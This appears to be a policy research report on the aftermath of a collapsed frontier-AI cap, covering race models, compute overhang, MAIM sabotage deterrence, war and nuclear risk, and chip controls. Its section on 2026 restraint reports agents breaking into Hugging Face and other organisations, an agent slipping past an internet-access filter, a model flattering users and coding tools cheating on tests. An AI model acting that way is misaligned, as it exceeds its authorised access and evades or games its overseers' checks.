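Each team in this model chooses its safety level once. *Racing to Ruin* points out that teams therefore can't watch each other, respond or agree to stop. They also can't copy each other's work, attack each other or make AI safer through research that builds up over the years. Every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, which no real developer does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race over time in which two companies choose their speed at every moment, while safety research advances at a fixed share, g, of full speed. A disaster can happen only when the leading company's capability is ahead of safety. Suppose g is one half, and racing side by side at full speed makes each company's profits grow by 20% a year. Keeping pace with safety then means growth of 10% a year. If the risk of disaster is constant whenever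 capability is ahead of safety, both companies do better at the safe pace once that risk exceeds 10% a year.

Rivals that could sustain restraint may still end up racing. In a middle range of risk, both restraint and racing are self-sustaining, and racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is high. Two rivals could therefore have the same technology and aims the day after a framework collapses as they had the day before, yet settle into a race that neither would quit on its own. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities for a while.

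### Would progress jump when a limit ended?

Some researchers worry that AI would advance suddenly once a limit on its development ended. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" for a situation in which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* explains the usual argument that a pause in training does little to stop chips from improving, so companies rush to use all the new hardware when the pause ends, and AI advances in one large jump instead of many small steps.

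At the chip speed assumed earlier, 100,000 chips complete a run at the cap of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the stock of chips doubled every six months, A would have 1.6 million after two years. On the day the cap ended, it could start a run 16 times larger and finish it in the same 29 days. Companies would already be using better algorithms under a cap of this kind, so the jump would come only from the extra chips. After a complete halt, they would also have two years of unused ideas for better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, those ideas would multiply the gain by another nine, from 16-fold to 144-fold.

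*AI pause will likely backfire* also warns that safety researchers would have only older, weaker models to study, and that some capabilities work would move underground or to countries with looser rules. It adds that a sudden jump could leave one or a few AI systems far ahead of all others.

An overhang can weaken an agreement long before it ends. In Gan's model of a pause between two countries, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.7 after two years, because its chips have multiplied while the leader's capability has stood still. Each country then has less time to respond to cheating and must spend more on monitoring. With Gan's illustrative costs, the pause stops being worth that expense after about 19 months. Verified safety research by both countries extends this to 25 months, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to 32. The AI Futures Project's proposal for a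 verified slowdown between the United States and China, described in Axios' *First look* (2026), includes a five-year pause, so it would need much cheaper monitoring or some control on the growth of chips.

#### Why the jump might be smaller, or worth the risk

A limit also gives companies less reason to invest. If they couldn't use more chips for frontier training, they might buy fewer. A stock of chips that doubled every year instead of every six months would grow fourfold in two years rather than sixteenfold. The reduction might be small, though, because companies also need chips to serve customers. Much also depends on whether progress after a pause would catch up with where it would have been or only resume its old rate, a question AI Impacts raises.

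A pause may not be harmful even if AI capabilities jump when it ends. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger one. In its scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month pause at the start lowers that chance by almost five percentage points, even if researchers learn nothing about safety during it. The developer waits with a fairly safe model, then has more chips and spends less time at the most dangerous levels. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk because the developer spends the year with a dangerous model.

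This result assumes that doubling the speed doubles the danger per month, so each step is equally dangerous at either speed. If doubling the speed tripled the danger per month, a jump would carry one and a half times as much total danger as the same jump at the original speed. Nobody has measured how the danger per month changes with speed, and it matters a good deal to the overhang argument.

Safety research could matter more than the jump. The same scenario assumes that a year of safety research with no growth in chips would cut the risk from 75% to about 40%. It takes these figures from the AI Futures Project, which judged that outside checks on companies' safety would have that effect. The assumption holds only if lessons from early models still apply to later ones, which *AI pause will likely backfire* gives reason to doubt.

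History offers little help, since *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* finds none. The nearest case among the arms treaties is probably the *Yamato*, the huge battleship that Japan began building after the limits expired. But the ship took years to build and Japan's rivals could build too, whereas a company could put its spare chips to work almost at once.

How the limit ends may therefore matter as much as how long it lasts. If A and B agreed to end it, they could raise it in stages and test each generation of models before moving to the next. After a breakdown, each would expect the other to use all its available resources.

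### Is speed or ambiguity more dangerous?

Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about the speed of AI development in separate chapters of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. Kreps thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI arrives, when governments know powerful AI is coming but can't tell what their rivals have or intend. A state that can't distinguish a defensive project from an offensive one assumes the worst and builds more, which alarms its rival. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to repeated crises, including those over Berlin and Cuba. If AGI arrives sooner, governments spend less time uncertain about their rivals.

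Kreps also expects AGI to help. It could forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to both economies. Governments could keep their own forecasting systems but use shared formats and tests. If two rivals got roughly similar forecasts, they might be less likely to misread each other. For this to work, governments would have to see one another's test results and the scale of their training, though not their code. Kreps concedes that a state might hide its progress while its rival disclosed its own.

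Brundage thinks that a fast, unregulated race makes companies and governments careless, and that this has already begun. In 2025, leading companies typically gave outside testers a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier they had sometimes held a model back for many months. Better procedures could explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that companies should then also have fixed more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code cheated on programming problems. These faults did limited harm, but Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027, when similar carelessness could be catastrophic.

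Kreps and Brundage are partly describing different races. Kreps defends a fast, open race, while Brundage objects to a fast race with weak rules and also wants verification. A race after a collapse would probably be fast and secretive, which neither of them defends. Kreps's argument counts more strongly against a long cap with poor inspections, which could prolong the uncertainty she fears, than against a cap with good inspections, which would remove much of it.

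Kreps and Brundage also expect very different timetables. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, so speeding up could remove decades of uncertainty. If Brundage is right about 2027, speeding up would barely shorten the wait, and there is less time to build the shared forecasts and habits of disclosure that Kreps's plan needs.

Some evidence could help decide between the two accounts. Brundage's would gain support if companies shorten their tests when a rival is about to release a model, and release more known faults as a result. Comparing the same company under strong and weak pressure would help, since its procedures also improve over time. Kreps's would gain support if governments' estimates of foreign AI became more accurate as progress sped up, and if rivals given the same forecasts reached similar conclusions about a crisis. How much companies disclose matters to both accounts. If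 they publish less as competition intensifies, Kreps's fast and open race may not be possible.

### Did competition defeat restraint in 2026?

In a race, a company that slowed down alone might achieve little. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers that each gain from arriving first but consider only part of the danger their speed creates. When they race, they get through the most dangerous period of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the period to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the risk falls by much less. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that companies will probably not keep promises to slow down alone, a prediction that can be tested against their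 conduct.

By 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all written into their policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did, as Brundage notes. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too, according to *Racing to Ruin*. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce. A month later, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, which is very close to what Gan's model predicts.

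The events of the summer are harder to fit to the prediction. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) says OpenAI also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, until 28 August. After its models breached three organisations during tests, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

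OpenAI went further in September, after an agent in training slipped past a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI gave up the launch during a fierce race, though no treaty or common rule required it to.

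In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. He proposed independent evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and cooperation between countries. The evaluators are the only part Anthropic committed to on its own, and they need not slow it down. Fudenberg and Koh report that Hassabis, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government rules could mainly protect the companies already ahead. The White House Accord provides for safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed, so each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

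AI companies still showed some restraint in 2026, but competition led Anthropic to drop its promise to stop over possible future dangers even if a rival continued. The pauses that year followed failures inside the company concerned, and the completed ones lasted only weeks. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that breaks into other people's computers can bring lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation. Much of this record comes from the companies themselves, so outsiders can't easily tell how much the pauses slowed progress.

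#### What companies can tell us about states

The record shows that a leading developer can stop major training runs at short notice and survive commercially, at least for a few weeks. This resolves one practical doubt about an emergency pause. It also suggests that a government might stop its own project after a frightening loss of control, even during a race, because the government itself would be in danger. It is much weaker evidence that a government would stop because of an accident in a rival country, or keep to a limit for years while nothing went wrong.

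Companies also have help that states lack. The American developers share courts and regulators, and Congress could bind them all to one rule, whereas no authority has power over both the United States and China. Staff who move between American companies also carry news of what each is doing. But a government can order all its own companies to slow down together, which no company can do to its competitors. A US-China agreement would then need the consent of two governments rather than a dozen firms. If it collapsed, those domestic orders would probably end too, and the companies in each country would be racing one another again as well as their foreign rivals.

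The biggest difference is in the stakes. When OpenAI stopped training in September, it risked losing customers to Anthropic and Google. A government that stopped alone might fear that its rival could soon defeat it militarily, so a few weeks' delay could seem far more dangerous to its generals than it did to OpenAI's shareholders.

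## Would a collapse make war between major powers more likely?

If a working cap on frontier AI collapsed, war between major powers would probably become somewhat more likely, because each side would know less about the other and fear it more. The collapse of today's much looser frameworks would add little to that risk.

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that for fear to lead to war, the rivalry must give leaders a motive to use force, and deterrence must then fail, so that they choose force despite its risks. After a collapse, this could happen if a state attacked a rival's AI programme, if military AI made a crisis worse, or if a country feared that AI would take away its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. But a collapse could also remove one possible cause of war if the agreement had allowed strikes on violators, as MIRI's draft treaty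 does.

### An attack on a rival's AI programme

Suppose the cap between A and B has just collapsed and the inspectors have left. B can see that A is building data centres, but not what A trains in them. B's leaders start to believe that A may soon have AI powerful enough to dominate them, and that the longer they wait, the less an attack will achieve.

An example with invented numbers shows how losing inspections could change B's decision. While inspectors were present, B saw a 2% chance that A was about to gain such power. An attack would remove 60% of that danger but carry a 10% risk of a major war, which B considers just as bad as domination. B's total risk would be about 11% if it attacked and 2% if it waited. Once the inspectors leave, B raises its estimate of the danger to 20%, although A may have done nothing new. Attacking now leaves a total risk of about 18%, slightly less than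 the 20% from waiting. B would still wait if it put the risk of war above 12%.

Katzke and Futerman explain why an attacker might expect to keep the war small. It could use cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons, and gamble that its victim would be too afraid of all-out nuclear war to respond in full. A non-nuclear attack might seem safe enough to be tempting. Katzke and Futerman think a state can race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what is at stake, don't know about the project or believe they can still win the race.

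China might well believe it can still win when it is only about seven months behind. Mueller adds that China may prefer to let American companies make the discoveries, then copy them and put them to better use. With that strategy, it would much rather spy on American laboratories than attack them. This reason for restraint would weaken if American companies became so secretive after a collapse that China could copy little.

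#### What the Gulf strikes show

Iran showed in March 2026 that data centres are easy to reach. During its war with the United States and Israel, it struck two Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Soliman's *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf’s AI Ambitions* (2026). The United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response, according to Goldman's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a warning that a $5,000 drone could take out a $20 billion site. It adds that American sites could also be vulnerable and that the Pentagon has little spare capacity to replace them in wartime.

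But Iran was already at war, and it wasn't trying to stop anyone from building advanced AI. Its Revolutionary Guards claimed that the data centres they hit supported enemy military and intelligence work. Asia Times' *What Iran's Amazon data center attacks reveal about modern war* (2026) cites researchers who noted that storing such data there would require special authorisation. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, interprets the strikes as an attempt to restore deterrence by hurting America's Gulf allies and the companies that invest there. An analyst quoted in Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) expects more such attacks, and not only in the Middle East. That seems likely in wars already under way, but the Gulf strikes are weak evidence of whether a nuclear power would start a war over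 AI.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They argue that if every major power can sabotage a rival's bid for dominance through AI, none will dare make a bid, because it would waste a fortune and invite attack.

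Their main worry is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one could turn a lead of a few months into overwhelming superiority, or lose control of what it built. Its rivals couldn't rely on a promise to use superintelligence peacefully, so they would have strong reasons to stop the project before it finished. Nuclear deterrence threatens revenge after an attack, but under MAIM a state acts first to disable a project it considers an imminent threat.

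The simplest version of MAIM needs no treaty, so it could operate immediately after a framework collapsed. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that something like it may be the default. The more stable versions also need verification, which would have ended with the framework.

#### What it requires

A has to detect B's project in time to sabotage it. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold doubts that states can watch each other well enough, and warns that a sudden advance could catch them off guard. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, fear that poor intelligence could lead a state to attack too early. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM. That is fair, but states still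 have to solve them if deterrence depends on watching a rival. In the earlier example of a secret six-month project, A had a 15% chance of noticing it each month. If A could be ready to sabotage the project within a month of noticing it, A would have a 56% chance of noticing in time.

MAIM also needs red lines, limits that a rival knows it can't cross without provoking an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully autonomous AI research as one. David Abecassis of MIRI objects that the resulting recursion, in which AI improves AI, could be over in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, and that states with good verification could set earlier limits. They add that red lines can be somewhat vague, since no rival has shut down the American power grid even though nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear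 response. Vagueness seems riskier here, because companies may automate research gradually. If B's AI did nearly all the work while a few people approved its plans each morning, B could say, perhaps sincerely, that its research wasn't fully autonomous.

A third requirement is that each side can still sabotage the other's projects. Frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most laboratories as "remarkably lax". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could make covert sabotage impossible. Each side could then threaten the other only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. MAIM's supporters therefore want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. This is a problem for whoever is ahead, because security against sabotage also prevents theft, and in Gan's model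 better security gives the leader more time to pause safely.

Finally, both sides have to keep the sabotage limited. MAIM's supporters want an agreed ladder of responses that starts with spying and covert sabotage, moves on to open cyberattacks, and reaches physical attacks on data centres only as a last resort. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives three precedents for sabotage, none of them against an equal: Allied operations against Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. The United States may also escalate in response to a cyberattack. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, it says it won't confine its responses to cyberspace, according to the Lowy Institute's *When war reaches cloud, AI becomes target*.

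#### Would the threat deter anyone?

Rehman and colleagues, and Abecassis separately, argue that the punishment under MAIM is too light. A state whose project is sabotaged loses much the same as one that gives its project up, so it may as well try. If dominance is worth 100 to B, and B has the 44% chance of success from the example above, B should go ahead unless it would lose more than 79 by failing. The loss of some data centres might amount to 20, so A would have to threaten something much worse than sabotage to deter B.

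Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM is useful even if a rival continues its AI project. The rival would have to spend money on defences instead of research, it might choose less dangerous methods, and its refusal to negotiate would show others what it intended. These are real benefits, but they fall short of the original promise that nobody would dare to try. They would also require a long campaign of sabotage between nuclear powers, which would give both sides many chances to misjudge each other.

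The threat of retaliation in kind wouldn't always deter an attack either. If state A has ten advanced data centres and state B has two, B may be willing to lose one of its own in exchange for one of A's best. Mueller, citing work with Rehman, compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen.

Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that one state could gain a decisive advantage when the leaders are only months apart, or that governments have the foresight to act in time. They also argue that sabotage is harder to trace than a nuclear attack and that retaliation for it is less reliable. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a recursion could turn a few months into a decisive lead and that intelligence agencies already routinely spy on rival technology. They think attribution is unnecessary because sabotage can stop a project even if nobody knows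 who did it. But the victim would still want to know who was responsible, and might blame the wrong country.

Writers also disagree about whether sabotage counts as aggression. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of it "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja see sabotage as self-defence against a state seeking total dominance, and expect other governments to accept this as they learn more about superintelligence. But B may honestly believe it is only building better software for its factories. The debate was still open in October 2026, when *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cited writers on both sides.

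### A crisis that military AI makes worse

A war could also start from a crisis unrelated to AI. Imagine that A's and B's fleets are facing each other near a disputed island. Since the collapse, both have put AI into service faster than they could test it. A drone fires on a ship it has misidentified, or a warning system stops reporting. Software on the other side recommends firing before that side's missiles are destroyed, and an officer has two minutes to decide.

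James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, identifies a problem that would make such moments worse. When a military system fails, its owner may be unable to tell whether it broke down by itself or an enemy hacked it. Suppose state A's satellite link breaks down by itself on 1% of days, and state B would certainly disable it before an attack. In peacetime, if A puts the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 10,000, a broken link raises its estimate to only about 1%. In a crisis, if A already puts the chance at 5%, a broken link raises its estimate to 84%. The link has a 26% chance of breaking down by itself at least once during a 30-day crisis.

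Fearon thinks this uncertainty could be a mild force for peace. If neither side can be sure that its own systems will work, both should hesitate to start a complex operation. That argument is more persuasive before a crisis, when doing nothing is safe, than once each side fears that the other is about to strike. Fearon makes an exception for a state that can clear out all enemy hacking while disabling its opponent's communications, which might briefly gain a large advantage. Better targeting could similarly help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. In general, though, he expects AI to favour defenders, because attackers must expose themselves to cross open ground.

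It is less clear how far accidents can lead to war. Kluth's September 2026 column, *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the AI rivalry to Thomas Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would start a fire on purpose, but either could by mistake. Mueller thinks the historical evidence is strong that wars don't start by accident, because leaders still have to decide to fight. But they can make that decision because of a false alarm, so a working US-China incident channel might matter most when trust between the two governments is lowest.

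#### Wargames with human players

Wargames offer limited evidence of how people might behave in such a crisis. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players lead governments and AI companies over several years. It reports that racing tended to be destabilising and that cooperation between countries was important for avoiding catastrophe. The evidence comes from the people who ran the games, not from a controlled experiment, and the game's rules partly determine how dangerous a race is.

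*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) put 214 national security experts, in teams, through a fictional crisis between the United States and China. This was closer to a controlled experiment, but it didn't compare a world where an AI agreement had collapsed with one where it still held. A game that made that comparison, with the crisis and the forces kept the same, would be much better evidence on whether a collapse makes war more likely.

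#### Simulations with language models

Lamparth and colleagues also ran the same crisis simulation with language models. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive, and small changes to the scenario affected them significantly. The models tested are now several generations old.

*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests newer models on short written dilemmas. In one, a prisoner's dilemma, the model advises the defence minister of a medium-sized state on whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to accelerate and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits. One answer from each model doesn't show how consistently it would make that choice. It also doesn't predict what a minister would do, because a minister's own country would be at stake. These tests are more useful as a warning to governments that might ask a model for advice in a crisis, because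 the advice could depend on which company's model they used.

### Could AI take away nuclear retaliation?

Nuclear powers rarely attack each other because the victim could strike back. In 1990, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give priority to weapons that could survive a first strike. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI could remove the ability to strike back by finding the submarines and mobile launchers that now survive by hiding. If one state expects a rival to gain that capability, it may attack the rival's AI programme, put its own nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert or, in the worst case, use them before it loses them.

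*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a simple formula for when a first strike would pay. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the strike itself. The strike pays only if the prize is worth more than

[I + (1 − π) × D]/π.

With I = 1 and D = 1,000, a strike with a 10% chance of working is worthwhile only if the prize is worth about 9,000. That threshold falls to 1,002 if the chance is 50% and to 112 if it is 90%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether AI could make a leader confident that a strike would succeed.

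#### Fearon's argument

Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give any leader good reason for such confidence against a country that has organised its nuclear forces well. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. With 200 targets and an independent 99% chance of destroying each, its chance of destroying them all would be only 13%. To reach 90%, it would need about a 99.95% chance for each.

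It would also have no way of knowing those figures. Nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire nuclear force, so an estimate of success would rest on simulations full of untested assumptions. A smarter AI could write a better simulation, but it couldn't test those assumptions either.

Defenders can also adapt by adding decoys, moving launchers at random and disconnecting command systems from outside networks. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A perfect missile shield would be even harder to achieve than a disarming strike, and an enemy could get around it by smuggling a bomb into the country or hiding one on the seabed.

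If Fearon is right, falling behind in AI is less dangerous than MAIM's supporters assume. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. Similarly, a state with superintelligence might be vastly richer and better armed than its rival and still be unable to conquer it safely. The rival would then have much less reason to risk a war to stop that state's AI project. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a darker conclusion because it assumes that whoever first builds and controls AGI will dominate its rivals completely, leaving them with no second strike, an assumption that Fearon's argument directly challenges.

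His case has weak points. He allows that highly effective mind control could defeat these defences, though he considers it fanciful. A country with few or old weapons might not adapt before a rival's AI improved. The new defences may also be dangerous, since a bomb hidden near a foreign port is easier to steal or misuse than one in a guarded silo.

Fearon thinks a planned surprise strike is unlikely, and expects the greater danger to come from each side's fear of being struck first in an intense crisis. Even a partial improvement in AI could make that fear worse. Suppose A would lose 100 if B struck first, and 80 if A struck first, because some of B's weapons would survive to retaliate. A should strike only if it thinks B is more than 80% likely to attack. If AI cut A's loss from striking first to 40, A should strike if it thinks the likelihood is above 40%. B could work this out too, which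 would give it more reason to strike before A did.

#### A mistaken belief may be enough

Even if Fearon is right, a leader who believes otherwise may attack a rival's AI programme, which is why Mueller emphasises expectations so heavily. In the formula above, π should therefore be the leader's own estimate. Brundage similarly warns that a state that believed a rival was close to neutralising its nuclear forces might feel it had to strike first.

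A collapse would make such mistakes harder to correct, because B would no longer have inspectors who could tell it that A's project was ordinary. AI companies also have good commercial reasons to exaggerate what their systems will soon do. Mueller advises the leading country to avoid overselling AI's military potential, but he acknowledges that companies influence these expectations much more than governments do. His advice is also in tension with MAIM, which can deter only if governments take the danger of superintelligence seriously.

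### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

A country that fears an attack on its AI programme can make the attack less likely to work, make it more damaging to the attacker, or make peace more attractive. Mueller recommends combining all three, but some of the measures work against each other.

| Approach | Examples | Main weakness | Where it conflicts with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect | Air defences, stronger computer security, backup sites | Expensive, and an attacker can pick the weakest point | Strong protection can look like preparation for a bid to dominate |
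| Threaten | Military retaliation, stated red lines | Hard to believe after a small attack, or to aim after an anonymous one | The forces needed to retaliate can frighten a rival |
| Reassure | Openness, shared technology, deliberate vulnerability | A bad reputation changes slowly, and promises can be broken | Openness can show a rival what to attack |

Protection works even against an attacker nobody can identify. It can include striking the other side's weapons first, which Mueller warns could start the war it was meant to prevent. Threats are cheaper for the United States, which already pays for a large military. They should work quite well against a massive missile strike, because even a small chance of nuclear war is frightening. They are less convincing against a virus that quietly spoils a training run. A precise red line can help, but attackers can also infer from it how far they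 can safely go.

Reassurance matters because a desperate state may attack even when it expects the war to go badly, as Japan did in 1941. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models how a leading state, A, might persuade another state, B, that A wouldn't use an AI advantage to dominate it. A can accept a penalty that applies only if it breaks its word, take a loss immediately, commit itself to a series of losses over time, or take a loss that it can later reduce. B then decides whether to attack.

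A sacrifice that A makes whatever it does later may be very weak evidence that A is restrained. If dominating B were worth 50 to an aggressive A, it would give up 10 to be left alone long enough to do it. A penalty for breaking its word would distinguish an aggressive A from a restrained one more clearly, but only if the penalty exceeded 50 and somebody could still impose it. A state that could defeat everyone else might refuse to accept the penalty, so the penalty would have to take effect automatically, perhaps through chips that stop working without B's consent.

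MAIM relies on deliberate vulnerability, which is probably the hardest form of reassurance for the United States to offer. The US AI industry is large and has many duplicate parts, and Mueller notes that private companies own most of it. Those companies would have to agree to leave their buildings and software exposed to a foreign military.

Some measures avoid most of these conflicts. Backup data centres make an attack less useful without threatening anyone, although they cost money. Better ways of tracing cyberattacks make retaliation more credible and reduce the risk of blaming the wrong country. Mueller would add regular talks between the United States and China on reducing AI risks, which need not expose either side's data centres to attack.

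## What plans exist for an AI race without rules?

Most government measures that could matter after the collapse of an AI cap were written for other purposes, such as keeping chips from China or making American models safer. Researchers have come closer to planning for a race, but their plans mostly start from an imagined crisis or an assumed level of political will, not from a broken agreement. Governments have no cap on frontier AI to plan around yet. They also keep many contingency plans secret, so public documents can't show everything they have prepared.

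### What governments already have

#### Chip controls

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions covered shipments, so Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to close this gap.

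Under the rule, a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a Chinese company access to a large amount of computing power. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the threshold is the computing power of about 750 H100s, and the rule also covers companies from Russia, Iran and other listed countries. Shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil also need a licence, unless the buyer is an American company that reports them each month. Data centres already renting out more than the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

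At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 750 H100s would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese company from training a frontier model in a foreign data centre without a licence. It does less to stop the company from serving customers. Linked data centres count together toward the threshold, but it could apparently rent 700 chips at each of 20 unconnected sites and run trained models on them.

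The rule may widen the American lead only slightly. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. The same think tank estimated that America's sixteenfold advantage in compute amounted to a 13-month lead, or about three months for each doubling. If that ratio holds, and if the think tank counted rented chips as Chinese when it compared the two countries, losing a quarter of its compute would set China back by little more than a month.

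American officials also struggle to find out where exported chips end up. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. At about $31,000 per H100, that would pay for roughly 150,000 chips, more than B needed for its secret run in the earlier example. Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China, but a single customer of that size could greatly affect an agreement. The United States does license limited shipments of Nvidia's older H200 chips to China.

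The Commerce Department issued a rule that it says is meant to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls. The same rule formally rescinded the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the department had never enforced. The Diffusion Rule included export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A US government that wanted to keep the country's best models from leaving after a collapse would have to write new controls.

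#### Pax Silica

Chip controls work better if the countries that make chips and host data centres cooperate. The United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition for this purpose, in December 2025. On 15 November 2026, the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

The full text, in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), commits the signatories to protect sensitive technologies from "hostile actors" and to safeguard infrastructure such as ports, power supplies and data networks. The signatories also plan working groups, and the proposed subjects include supply chains and AI security. Officials discussed what these groups could deliver over the following six months, according to WAM's *Omran Sharaf participates in Pax Silica Founders Retreat in San Francisco* (2026).

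The declaration is about economic security and doesn't mention AI treaties or commit any signatory to stop selling a particular product if a crisis begins. If a rival restarted forbidden training, the coalition would have a list of things worth protecting but would still have to negotiate a response.

Some of the most important countries in the chip supply chain had not signed by that date, including Taiwan, home of TSMC, and the Netherlands, home of ASML. The American official in charge of Pax Silica expected the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden and the European Commission to sign the following week, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). The EU had joined the coalition's original declaration in June, as the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports.

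Even the members don't fully trust each other. The day after Singapore signed, the US Commerce Department named it as one of five countries with a high risk of chip diversion. The Netherlands and France oppose the MATCH Act, an American bill that would further restrict ASML's sales and servicing in China. Congress is adding the bill to its annual defence legislation, according to IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026).

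#### The White House Accord

The White House Accord, a voluntary agreement six companies signed in September, is meant to make American companies' own models safer. On 3 December, officials and the companies set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA (2026).

By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an outside auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce how it will keep its models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

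After a collapse, the US government could ask these teams and auditors what American companies were training. It would need to know this to reassure China or organise a pause, but the Accord gives the government no power to order a pause.

#### Emergency plans for AI incidents

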